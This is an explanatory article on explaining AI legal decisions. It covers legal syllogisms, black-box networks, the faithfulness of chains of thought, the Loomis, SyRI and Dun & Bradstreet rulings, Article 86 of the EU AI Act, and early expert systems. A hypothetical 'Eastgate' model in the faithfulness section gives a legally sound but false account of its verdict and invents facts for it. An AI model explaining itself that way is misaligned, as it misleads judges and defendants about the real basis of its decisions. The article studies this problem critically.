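# Explaining Black-Box Legal Decisions: Accountability, Early Barriers to Adoption and Syllogistic Prompting

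## Legal syllogisms, black boxes and faithful explanations

Explainability in legal artificial intelligence concerns whether anyone can find out why a computer system that predicts or proposes legal decisions reached a given result. Courts normally have to give reasons for their rulings, and lawyers expect something similar from a machine that does part of a court's work. Much of the research deals with legal judgment prediction, in which a program uses a description of the facts of a case to predict the outcome, such as the criminal charge or the length of the sentence. Older legal programs applied handwritten rules that a user could follow line by line. Most current ones learn from examples, and many return a verdict without reasons. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also write a legal argument for the verdict, but even a legally sound argument may give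 a false account of how the model reached that verdict.

### The legal syllogism

Lawyers often set out the application of a rule as a legal syllogism, a deduction from a legal rule and the facts of a case to a judgment. The rule is the major premise, and the facts brought under it are the minor premise. Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, illustrate the form with a Chinese criminal case. A and B quarrel. A kicks B to the ground and, using coercion, takes B's phone, which is worth 840 yuan. The relevant rule stands in Article 263 of the Chinese criminal code, available in English as China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). It covers anyone who takes property "by violence, coercion or any other method", and the basic offence carries three to ten years in prison. In words, the syllogism runs:

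- Major premise: whoever takes another person's property by violence or coercion commits robbery.
- Minor premise: A took B's phone by violence or coercion.
- Conclusion: A committed robbery.

In logical notation, let F(x) stand for "x takes another person's property by violence or coercion", R(x) for "x commits robbery" and a for the defendant. The sign ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if … then", and ∴ means "therefore":

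- ∀x (F(x) → R(x))
- F(a)
- ∴ R(a)

The deduction has two steps. First, the rule applies to A as it does to everyone, so if A took property by violence or coercion, A committed robbery. Second, A did take property that way, so A committed robbery. *On the Legal Syllogism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2019) includes an "ought" in the general form: for every x, if x is F, then x ought to be G. In the phone case, the "ought" appears in the rule that whoever commits robbery ought to go to prison.

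### Choosing the rule and classifying the facts

Anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion, and a few lines of code can derive it, but establishing the premises is harder.

The choice of rule matters because Article 263 sets no minimum value for basic robbery, while Articles 264 and 267, on theft and forcible seizure, normally apply only to a "relatively large amount" of property. Both articles make exceptions for repeat offenders, and Article 264 also makes them for burglary and some other forms of theft. According to Xinhua's *China raises threshold for recognizing theft* (2013), China's highest court and highest prosecution office put the figure for theft at 1,000 yuan and above, and allowed half that sum in listed situations, such as when the thief already has a record for theft. A phone worth 840 yuan would therefore usually fall short, so A may have committed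 no crime under the theft rule but faces at least three years in prison under the robbery rule.

The facts need classifying too. A bystander would describe a quarrel, a kick and a phone changing hands; "coercion" is already a lawyer's word for part of that scene. Suppose the kick ended the quarrel, and A noticed the phone only afterwards and picked it up while B lay on the ground. One lawyer might still see a robbery. Another might see an assault followed by the theft of something too cheap to count. Duarte d'Almeida describes a device of the German legal theorist Robert Alexy that brings such choices into the open: one inserts further premises between the rule and the facts. If M(x) stands for "x takes a phone from someone whom x has just kicked to the ground", the argument becomes:

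- ∀x (F(x) → R(x))
- ∀x (M(x) → F(x))
- M(a)
- ∴ R(a)

The verdict does not follow without the second line. The judge has to supply and defend that line, because no statute contains it and no witness could testify to it.

Lines of this kind are necessary because legal terms have open texture, meaning they are too vague for the rule to settle how they apply to new facts. The standard example is a rule against vehicles in a park, imagined by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the rule leaves it uncertain whether roller skates or a bicycle count. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts that Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones, while his American opponent Lon Fuller insisted that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample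 was a Second World War truck that some townspeople want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial, which is certainly a vehicle but hardly falls within the rule's purpose. Hart therefore thought that in many cases only the deduction remains to be done, whereas Fuller thought somebody always has to consider the rule's purpose first. The same dispute arises over the words "any other method" in Article 263, which do not settle whether the article covers a man who waits until his companion has drunk himself unconscious and then takes his phone.

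Even when the facts clearly fit a rule's wording, that fit may not decide the case. In January 2026 the Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), China's highest prosecution office, published a guiding case about a suspect named Zhu. Committing theft several times is a crime under Article 264 whatever the amount. Under the guidance, however, prosecutors should not treat "multiple thefts" as a crime where the circumstances are significantly minor and the harm minimal. The premise "whoever steals several times commits a crime" was too broad because another article of the code limits it. In *Legal Reasoning and Interpretation*, Tatiana Duarte describes legal reasoning as defeasible because a conclusion that is correct for now may fall when further information arrives. She regards the syllogism as a way to test whether a rule applies, not to find the answer. Lawyers interpret the rule and the facts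 in light of each other, and both premises result from that process.

### Internal and external justification

The legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski called the two parts of the task internal and external justification. A decision is internally justified if it follows from its premises, and externally justified if those premises are warranted. The argument "Whoever wears a red hat commits robbery; A wore a red hat; therefore A committed robbery" is internally justified but has no external justification. In the phone case, external justification would include the evidence that A kicked B, the authority of Article 263, and the argument that taking a phone from someone on the ground amounts to coercion.

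*Legal Adjudication, Material Correctness, and Moral Objectivity* (2025) argues that easy and hard cases need the same kind of justification, and that some theorists have held that easy cases need only internal justification because of a confusion over the word "justification". That seems right, since the premises in an easy case still have to be true even though nobody contests them.

Scholars disagree about how much of a judgment the syllogism captures. In 1764 the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria wanted criminal judges to construct "a perfect syllogism" in every case and not to interpret the law at all. Hardly anyone holds that view now. Modern defenders of the syllogism, including Hart, claim only that a well-argued application of a rule can be restated in this form. Duarte d'Almeida rejects even this narrower claim. He argues that convicting someone is an action a court performs, and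 "A committed robbery" does not imply that this court ought to convict A. That conclusion needs a further premise about the duties of courts, which a statement of the rule on robbery does not contain. The missing premise is seldom controversial, but without it the three-line syllogism is not a full argument for a judgment.

Hart also distinguished how judges reach their decisions from the standards by which others assess the reasons given for them. A judge may reach a verdict on a hunch and then write a justification that meets every professional standard. Defenders of the legal syllogism offer it as a model of the justification, not of the judge's thinking. When a machine prints a syllogism, readers can easily forget this and take the steps as a record of how the machine worked.

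### Black boxes and trained networks

A black box is a system whose outputs people can observe, but neither its users nor the people it affects can tell how it gets from input to output. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, gives two possible causes. Observers may not know the internals or may have no access to them, as when a company keeps a scoring formula secret. Or they may have full access but find the internals too complex to interpret. Publishing a secret formula does little to help people understand it if it is too complex.

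A trained neural network is a black box because it is so complex. The network turns its input into numbers. In each of many layers, it multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It starts with more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them slightly, over a great many examples, so that the network's outputs come closer to the desired ones. A large network has billions of weights. An engineer who printed them all would find no entry for "coercion" or Article 263, because whatever the network has learned about robbery is spread across weights that also serve other purposes.

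Mittelstadt distinguishes between explaining how such a system works in general and explaining why it produced a particular output. A defendant mostly needs the second kind of explanation, which may be possible without fully understanding the system, for example if a single feature of the file made the difference to the result.

### Language models, prompts and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a given text continues. After the words "A took the phone by force, so A committed", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. "Robbery" probably gets a high one and "theft" a lower one. A program selects one word or fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces whole answers, including legal arguments. Developers usually train the model further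 on instructions and feedback so that it answers a question when it might otherwise add more questions.

A prompt is the text that a model receives, including the question, any documents and any instructions on how to answer. It doesn't change the model's weights, but two prompts with the same facts can produce different verdicts from the same model, so researchers study the wording of prompts as a method in its own right. A prompt that includes no solved examples is called "zero-shot". Syllogistic prompting, which Jiang and Yang proposed for legal cases, instructs the model to state the rule, then the facts, then the judgment.

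A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, computes 5² + 12² = 169, takes the square root to get 13, adds the three sides and answers 30. Users can ask for such steps with a prompt like "think step by step", and developers can train a model to write them unprompted. The model generates its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can affect the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to the way spoken intermediate steps can help a person who is thinking out loud. But the network may also have produced "30" from the question alone, in which case the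 steps contributed nothing. A legal syllogism that a model writes before its verdict is also a chain of thought, so it too may have contributed nothing to the verdict.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Researchers express this doubt by distinguishing "plausible" explanations from "faithful" ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took both terms from earlier work and, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged other researchers to keep them separate. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a separate component trained to imitate human-written explanations may produce highly plausible texts, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the original model works.

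A legally sound justification can be an unfaithful explanation of a model's verdict. Suppose a model trained on old judgments from a city where one police station, Eastgate, dealt mainly with robberies has learned to return "robbery" whenever the name Eastgate stands at the head of a file. Given Eastgate's file on A, it generates a syllogism stating that whoever takes property by coercion commits robbery, that A took B's phone by coercion, and that A therefore committed robbery. The deduction is valid, the rule is good law, the facts are true and the verdict is correct, so the syllogism meets the standards of both internal and external justification. However, it is false as an account of why the model returned "robbery". If somebody rewrites the file so that A merely finds the phone on a park bench, the model still returns "robbery" and invents an act of coercion for the minor premise. If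 somebody keeps the coercion but changes the name of the station, the verdict becomes theft. The faithful explanation would be that the file came from Eastgate, which no court could accept as a reason.

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. The written steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on those steps and not on a hidden factor that they conceal. The account must be complete, which means it discloses every critical cause but not necessarily every computation. It must also be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or legal constraints. The Eastgate syllogism meets only the soundness condition. Soundness fits poorly with the other conditions, because a report of a model's bad reasoning can still be accurate. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict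 requirement, but they later call the four conditions jointly necessary.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge then acts on a false belief about why the model made the prediction. The judge cannot detect the problem by reading more carefully, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to exclude human ratings from any measurement of faithfulness.

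They give the same warning about usefulness. In their fictional example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlighting than without it because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but none of the highlights are related to how the system reached its output.

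Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably impossible because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that may vary across tasks and kinds of input. A model's syllogisms might then closely reflect how it reaches its verdicts in plain robberies, but do so poorly in cases where the kick and the taking of the phone are hard to connect.

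## What courts and statutes demand when a machine decides

The reasons for a legal decision matter most to the person who lost, who can use them to appeal, correct mistakes, look for bias and find out who is responsible. Three court rulings and one statute show how far the law protects these uses when a computer supplies part of the decision.

### What reasons do for the losing party

Suppose a court convicts A of robbing B of the 840-yuan phone and gives no reasons. A's lawyer cannot tell whether the judge believed that A kicked B to get the phone, or thought that taking a phone after any fight counts as robbery. The lawyer would contest the first with evidence and the second with legal argument. A higher court could rehear the whole case, but it could not review the judge's reasoning.

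American courts that review sentences depend on the sentencing judge's reasons. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), repeated the state's rule that a judge may not pass sentence without "an explained judicial reasoning process". Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added in a separate opinion that the explanation allows appeal judges to determine whether the sentencing judge used discretion properly.

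Some errors can come to light even if the decision gives no reasons. If A sees the file, A can point out that it gives the wrong price for the phone. But A cannot correct a misreading of "coercion" that nobody has written down. Similarly, statistics may show that a court convicts migrants more often than locals on similar facts, but they cannot show whether origin affected a particular migrant's conviction.

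The person who signs a decision that relies on a machine is still formally responsible for it, but may be unable to justify it. The Advisory Division of the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, raised this problem in an opinion that the Hague District Court (2020) quoted. The Division wrote that users of a self-learning system do not understand why it finds a link, so an authority that relies even partly on the system cannot properly justify its decisions. The Division also mentioned programs that predict the outcomes of court cases fairly accurately. Their predictions are not based on the merits of a case, so the programs cannot give the legal reasons that every individual case requires.

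### A secret risk score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a risk assessment by COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff decide on placement, supervision and treatment.

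COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for pretrial risk, the general risk of reoffending and the risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

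Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe treats COMPAS as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores, so Loomis could not check the scores. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case about a death sentence that rested partly on a report the defence had not seen. The leading opinion in the US Supreme Court found a denial of due process because the defendant had no chance to deny or explain the information. Loomis also objected that COMPAS assessed him using group data and took his gender into account.

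The Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison with *Gardner* imperfect. Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment, which listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests. He could have corrected a wrong answer, or argued that other facts made the scores inaccurate. This reasoning covers errors in the information that went into COMPAS, but not errors in how the program used it. Neither Loomis nor the judge had the formula, so if COMPAS gave the 12 arrests far too much weight, nobody in the courtroom could have known.

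The secrecy of COMPAS also left a dispute over gender unresolved. Loomis contended that the program treated gender as a risk factor, and the state replied that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court nevertheless held that using gender made the scores more accurate.

Researchers can test a secret program by comparing its scores with what offenders later do. The court reviewed several such studies without endorsing any of them. New York State had found the accuracy of COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates, but a second California study in 2010 found it reliable, except for its violence scale, which fell below the usual standard. The news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that black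 defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher-risk. Northpointe disputed this finding. Nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin.

Even a favourable study would not have explained Loomis's own scores. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even without having committed a violent offence. Such a person needs to know what raised their score, which an accuracy rate for the whole population does not show.

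The court upheld the sentence unanimously. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may the scores be the determining factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written warning on these points:

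- Northpointe's trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample and lacks a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
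- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. The requirement of independent factors is also weaker than it sounds. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, which was also one of the main factors the sentencing judge cited besides COMPAS. When the judge said that COMPAS corroborated his view of Loomis, he was probably counting some of the same arrests twice.

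The justices also gave weight to the judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS. If that is true, COMPAS did not affect the sentence, but nobody could test his claim.

In separate opinions, Roggensack insisted that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, though outsiders can't easily check which a judge has done, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the program worked and received few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. Abrahamson would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

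### A fraud-detection system that the court could not verify

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. It could link files from 17 broad categories of personal data and compare them with a risk model. According to the state, the model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and a total below a cut-off produced no hit. Analysts at a government inspectorate reviewed the hits and decided whom to report.

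A risk report did not itself stop anyone's benefits, and officials could not use it as the only basis for a sanction. But it could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could learn of it on request. The law did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a report about them existed.

Several civil society organisations sued the state, claiming that SyRI used deep learning (many-layered neural networks) and searched large amounts of data for patterns. The state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing data. It refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their conduct. The Hague District Court concluded that it could not verify the state's description. For the purposes of the case, it accepted that the state was not currently using deep learning, but noted that the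 law allowed it.

On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation on SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only where necessary in a democratic society. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, but they could not verify how the decision tree worked and found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. They also saw a risk of hidden bias. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the system might have made links based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background. Without insight into the model, the judges could not tell whether human review of the hits was enough to remove that risk.

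The two courts faced similar secrecy and reached opposite results, partly because the burden of proof differed. In Wisconsin, a defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, whereas in The Hague the state had to justify an interference with private life. The lack of information therefore hurt the defendant in the first case and the state in the second. The cases also differed in scope, since Loomis challenged his own sentence and the Dutch organisations challenged a law.

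The court in The Hague ruled for the organisations challenging SyRI but refused to order the state to disclose the risk models, so they did not learn how SyRI selected people. The court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" to the lack of other legal safeguards that would compensate. The ruling therefore did not create a right to see the model. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal.

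### The refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman known in the case as CK after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

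The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from further disclosure, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that this was enough, so CK sued again.

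The Vienna court that heard this second case saw clear signs that the information was false, because a person with CK's score should not have failed a credit check for a payment of 10 euros a month. The court feared that the right to information would be worthless if companies could supply incorrect accounts. It appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

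The Vienna court then referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU reasoned that the information is meant to help people contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it reached. The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form.

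Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this requirement, because most people could not use either to contest the decision. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, Dun & Bradstreet might say that she would have passed if she had been ten years older. Anyone with access to the system could check this by changing the age and rerunning the assessment.

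The words "actually applied" seem to mean that the explanation must be faithful. A clear and sensible account of how credit agencies assess customers would not be enough if Dun & Bradstreet had assessed CK in some other way. The CJEU applied this requirement to the "equal weighting" account. If the actual profiling differed from the result the company had sent to CK, the company had to explain the difference and show how it had reached the actual result.

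An explanation is hard to make both faithful and concise. The complete formula would be the most faithful account, but the CJEU rejected it as an explanation, and any shorter version leaves something out. This may be manageable for a score that combines a limited number of known factors. With a large neural network, the company may not know what principles the network applied. A strict reading of the judgment would then bar the company from using the network for solely automated decisions about people. The CJEU did not go that far, and the case concerned a credit score that the expert thought a formula could explain.

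A company cannot refuse to answer just by invoking trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a blanket rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

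*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weigh their data. But unlike in Loomis, the procedure lets an independent body see the secret formula. That body could also compare the formula with the company's explanation, although the CJEU asked it only to balance the competing interests.

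### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions involving AI, even if the decision isn't fully automated. It applies when a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision about someone on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision". The article allows for exceptions in other laws.

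Annex III of the Act lists the systems concerned. Its category for the administration of justice includes systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts. This nearly describes the legal syllogism, so a language model that drafts judgments for a court would normally fall into this category.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is still unclear. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the amendment postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the main duties for those systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It left the date of Article 86 unchanged, but that article applies only to high-risk systems.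 The amended text does not settle whether people can use the right before the classification rules apply. A deployer could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, while an affected person could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

If a system is on the market or in use before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If courts count as public authorities, a court that installs a drafting system in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design may not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until August 2030.

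### Who owes an explanation, and of what

| Source | Who has to act | What they must provide | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | Sentencing judges and the authors of presentence reports | Independent factors that support the sentence, and written warnings about COMPAS | How COMPAS calculated the score |
| Hague District Court | The Dutch state | Insight into the risk model, or safeguards that compensate for its absence | An individual's access to the model |
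| CJEU | Organisations responsible for solely automated decisions | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Decisions in which a human takes a real part |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of the listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Why the system produced its output |

The CJEU's standard is the most demanding of the four, but it is unlikely to apply to most uses of AI in courts. The GDPR does not govern criminal prosecutions, which a separate EU directive covers. In civil cases, Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a judge will normally sign the judgment.

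Article 22 can cover a decision even if a person signs it. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A litigant could try the same argument against a judge who approves a model's drafts without examining them. The organisations in the SyRI case argued that removing false hits by hand was not meaningful human intervention, but the Hague District Court left open whether Article 22 applied.

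Suppose a judge in a civil case reads a language model's draft, agrees with it and signs it. Article 86 would cover this decision once the article fully applies. The court could probably comply by stating that the model prepared a draft, that the judge reviewed it, and which facts and rule the judgment was based on. The *Loomis* approach would also require reasons that support the result without the model. The losing party could appeal against those reasons, but would still not know why the model proposed that result or whether the judge would have reached it without the draft.

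## Why lawyers did not adopt the systems of the 1980s and 1990s

Lawyers made little use of the legal programs that researchers built in the 1980s and 1990s, even though most of these programs gave reasons for their conclusions. *Explanation in AI and law* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bollegala, 2020) describes explanation as central to AI systems for legal reasoning from the beginning. The lack of explanation was a serious objection to neural networks, but the best-known programs of the time were legal expert systems, which apply handwritten legal rules or encoded cases to facts that the user enters.

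### The "why" and "how" commands

Legal expert systems took their method of explanation from medicine. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. Medical experts supplied its rules, each of which linked findings to a conclusion and gave a number for the strength of the evidence. The program worked backwards from the question it had to answer. It looked for rules that could answer the question, then tried to establish their conditions, either from further rules or by requesting information from the doctor.

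Every request therefore came from a rule. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code to help him find errors. The team then realised that showing a doctor the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. Randall Davis later developed the command into two, WHY and HOW.

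*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how a doctor can use MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands in one consultation. MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program displays a rule with three conditions that it has already established, about the organism's staining, shape and need for oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8 on a scale that ends at 1) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that the program needs the family to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW and the number of a condition. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN displays the rule that established it, and for the staining condition, it displays a message that the doctor supplied the answer earlier.

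MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program took them from a record of the rules it had tried. But it had no information about why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions. A doctor could learn that an infection from outside the hospital pointed to one family of bacteria, but not why. The project's members found this especially limiting when they tried to use MYCIN to teach students, who did not already know the rules.

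### A statute as a computer program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, applied the method to legislation. They worked at Imperial College London and used Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and "if" rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into about 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help. The group used a small computer to run about 150 of them, which covered how people acquire British citizenship.

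Section 1(1) of the Act gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force, provided that at least one parent is then a British citizen or settled in the country. In the group's example, the user wants to know whether a child called Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Leaving out some routine questions, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Peter was a citizen on that date if he was alive, had acquired citizenship by then and had not lost it since. The program first has to establish that he acquired it.
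2. It tries section 1(1). The user enters that Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. The Act came into force on 1 January 1983, so only the condition about a parent remains.
3. The user names William as the father. On 31 December 1982 William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies with the right to live in the United Kingdom. Section 11(1) turned such people into British citizens the next day, so William was one when Peter was born.
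4. The user confirms that Peter has never renounced his citizenship and that nobody has deprived him of it. The program concludes that Peter was a British citizen under section 1(1).

When the program prompts for the father's name, the user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that connects this question to the original one: a father is a parent, a parent with British citizenship satisfies section 1(1), and Peter then acquires citizenship at birth. After the result, typing "how" displays the final rule with its four conditions. Typing "how 2" shows the rule behind the second condition, that Peter acquired citizenship on 3 May 1983.

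Each step is a small legal syllogism. The major premise comes from the Act, and the minor premises come from the user or from earlier steps. The printout is an internal justification of the result, and it is faithful because the program reached the result through those steps.

The program contributes much less to external justification. The Act contains phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" but does not define them. The group chose the simplest solution, which was to assume that such conditions hold and mention them in the answer, for example by saying that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Another option is to let the user decide whether a vague term applies. Popple (1990) points out in *Legal Expert Systems* that this is satisfactory only if the user is a legal expert, and even then the program leaves the hard part of the work to the user.

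A program can also follow its rules perfectly and still get the law wrong. The Act presumes that a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent, unless someone shows the contrary. Prolog normally treats any statement it cannot prove as false. Sergot and colleagues noticed that if they relied on this convention throughout, a program with no information about the parents would infer that the baby had no qualifying parent and wrongly fail to grant citizenship. They rewrote the rule so that the condition fails only if the user has identified both parents and neither qualifies. To discover the original mistake, someone had to compare the program with the Act, because an accurate record of the program's steps would not have been enough to reveal it.

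### Explanations from earlier cases

Courts settle many vague terms case by case, so developers could try to turn the decisions into further rules. Popple argues that this would produce an inadequate system even if its answers were right, because an answer alone is of little use to a lawyer. Lawyers need to argue that a helpful precedent does not differ from the present case in any way that matters, or that an unhelpful one does. A rule that summarises twenty cases doesn't provide the material for either argument.

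FINDER, an Australian program that Popple describes, was better suited to this work. It dealt with disputes between the finder of an object and someone else who claimed it. Legal experts chose the leading cases and the features that mattered in them, and the program weighted each feature according to how much it varied across the cases. For a new dispute, it found the most similar earlier case and followed its result. It listed the differences between the two disputes, then did the same for the most similar case with the opposite result. This gave the lawyer a precedent to rely on and the one that the other side would probably cite. The explanation was also faithful, because the case that the program cited had determined its answer.

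HYPO, an American program from 1987, and its successor CATO also worked with cases. Sartor and Bench-Capon note that the two programs produced arguments for and against a party without assessing which were better, and took no account of when or where a court had decided a case. Because HYPO reached no verdict, its explanations consisted of the arguments themselves, and the lawyer still had to judge them. Popple wanted a system that combined both approaches by applying statutory rules until it came to an open-textured term and then turning to the cases.

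### The explanations that users accepted

Most developers assumed that explanations would make people more willing to use their programs. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) observes that people had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN, although no theory justified it. One of the few experiments on the subject dealt with auditors. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered three types of explanation:

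- A trace shows the steps that led to the conclusion, as MYCIN's HOW command did.
- A justification gives the reasons for accepting a step, which MYCIN could not do.
- A strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan for solving the problem.

Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expect the same in other fields where decisions require judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Law fits this description well, but a laboratory study of twenty auditors can't show how lawyers would behave at work.

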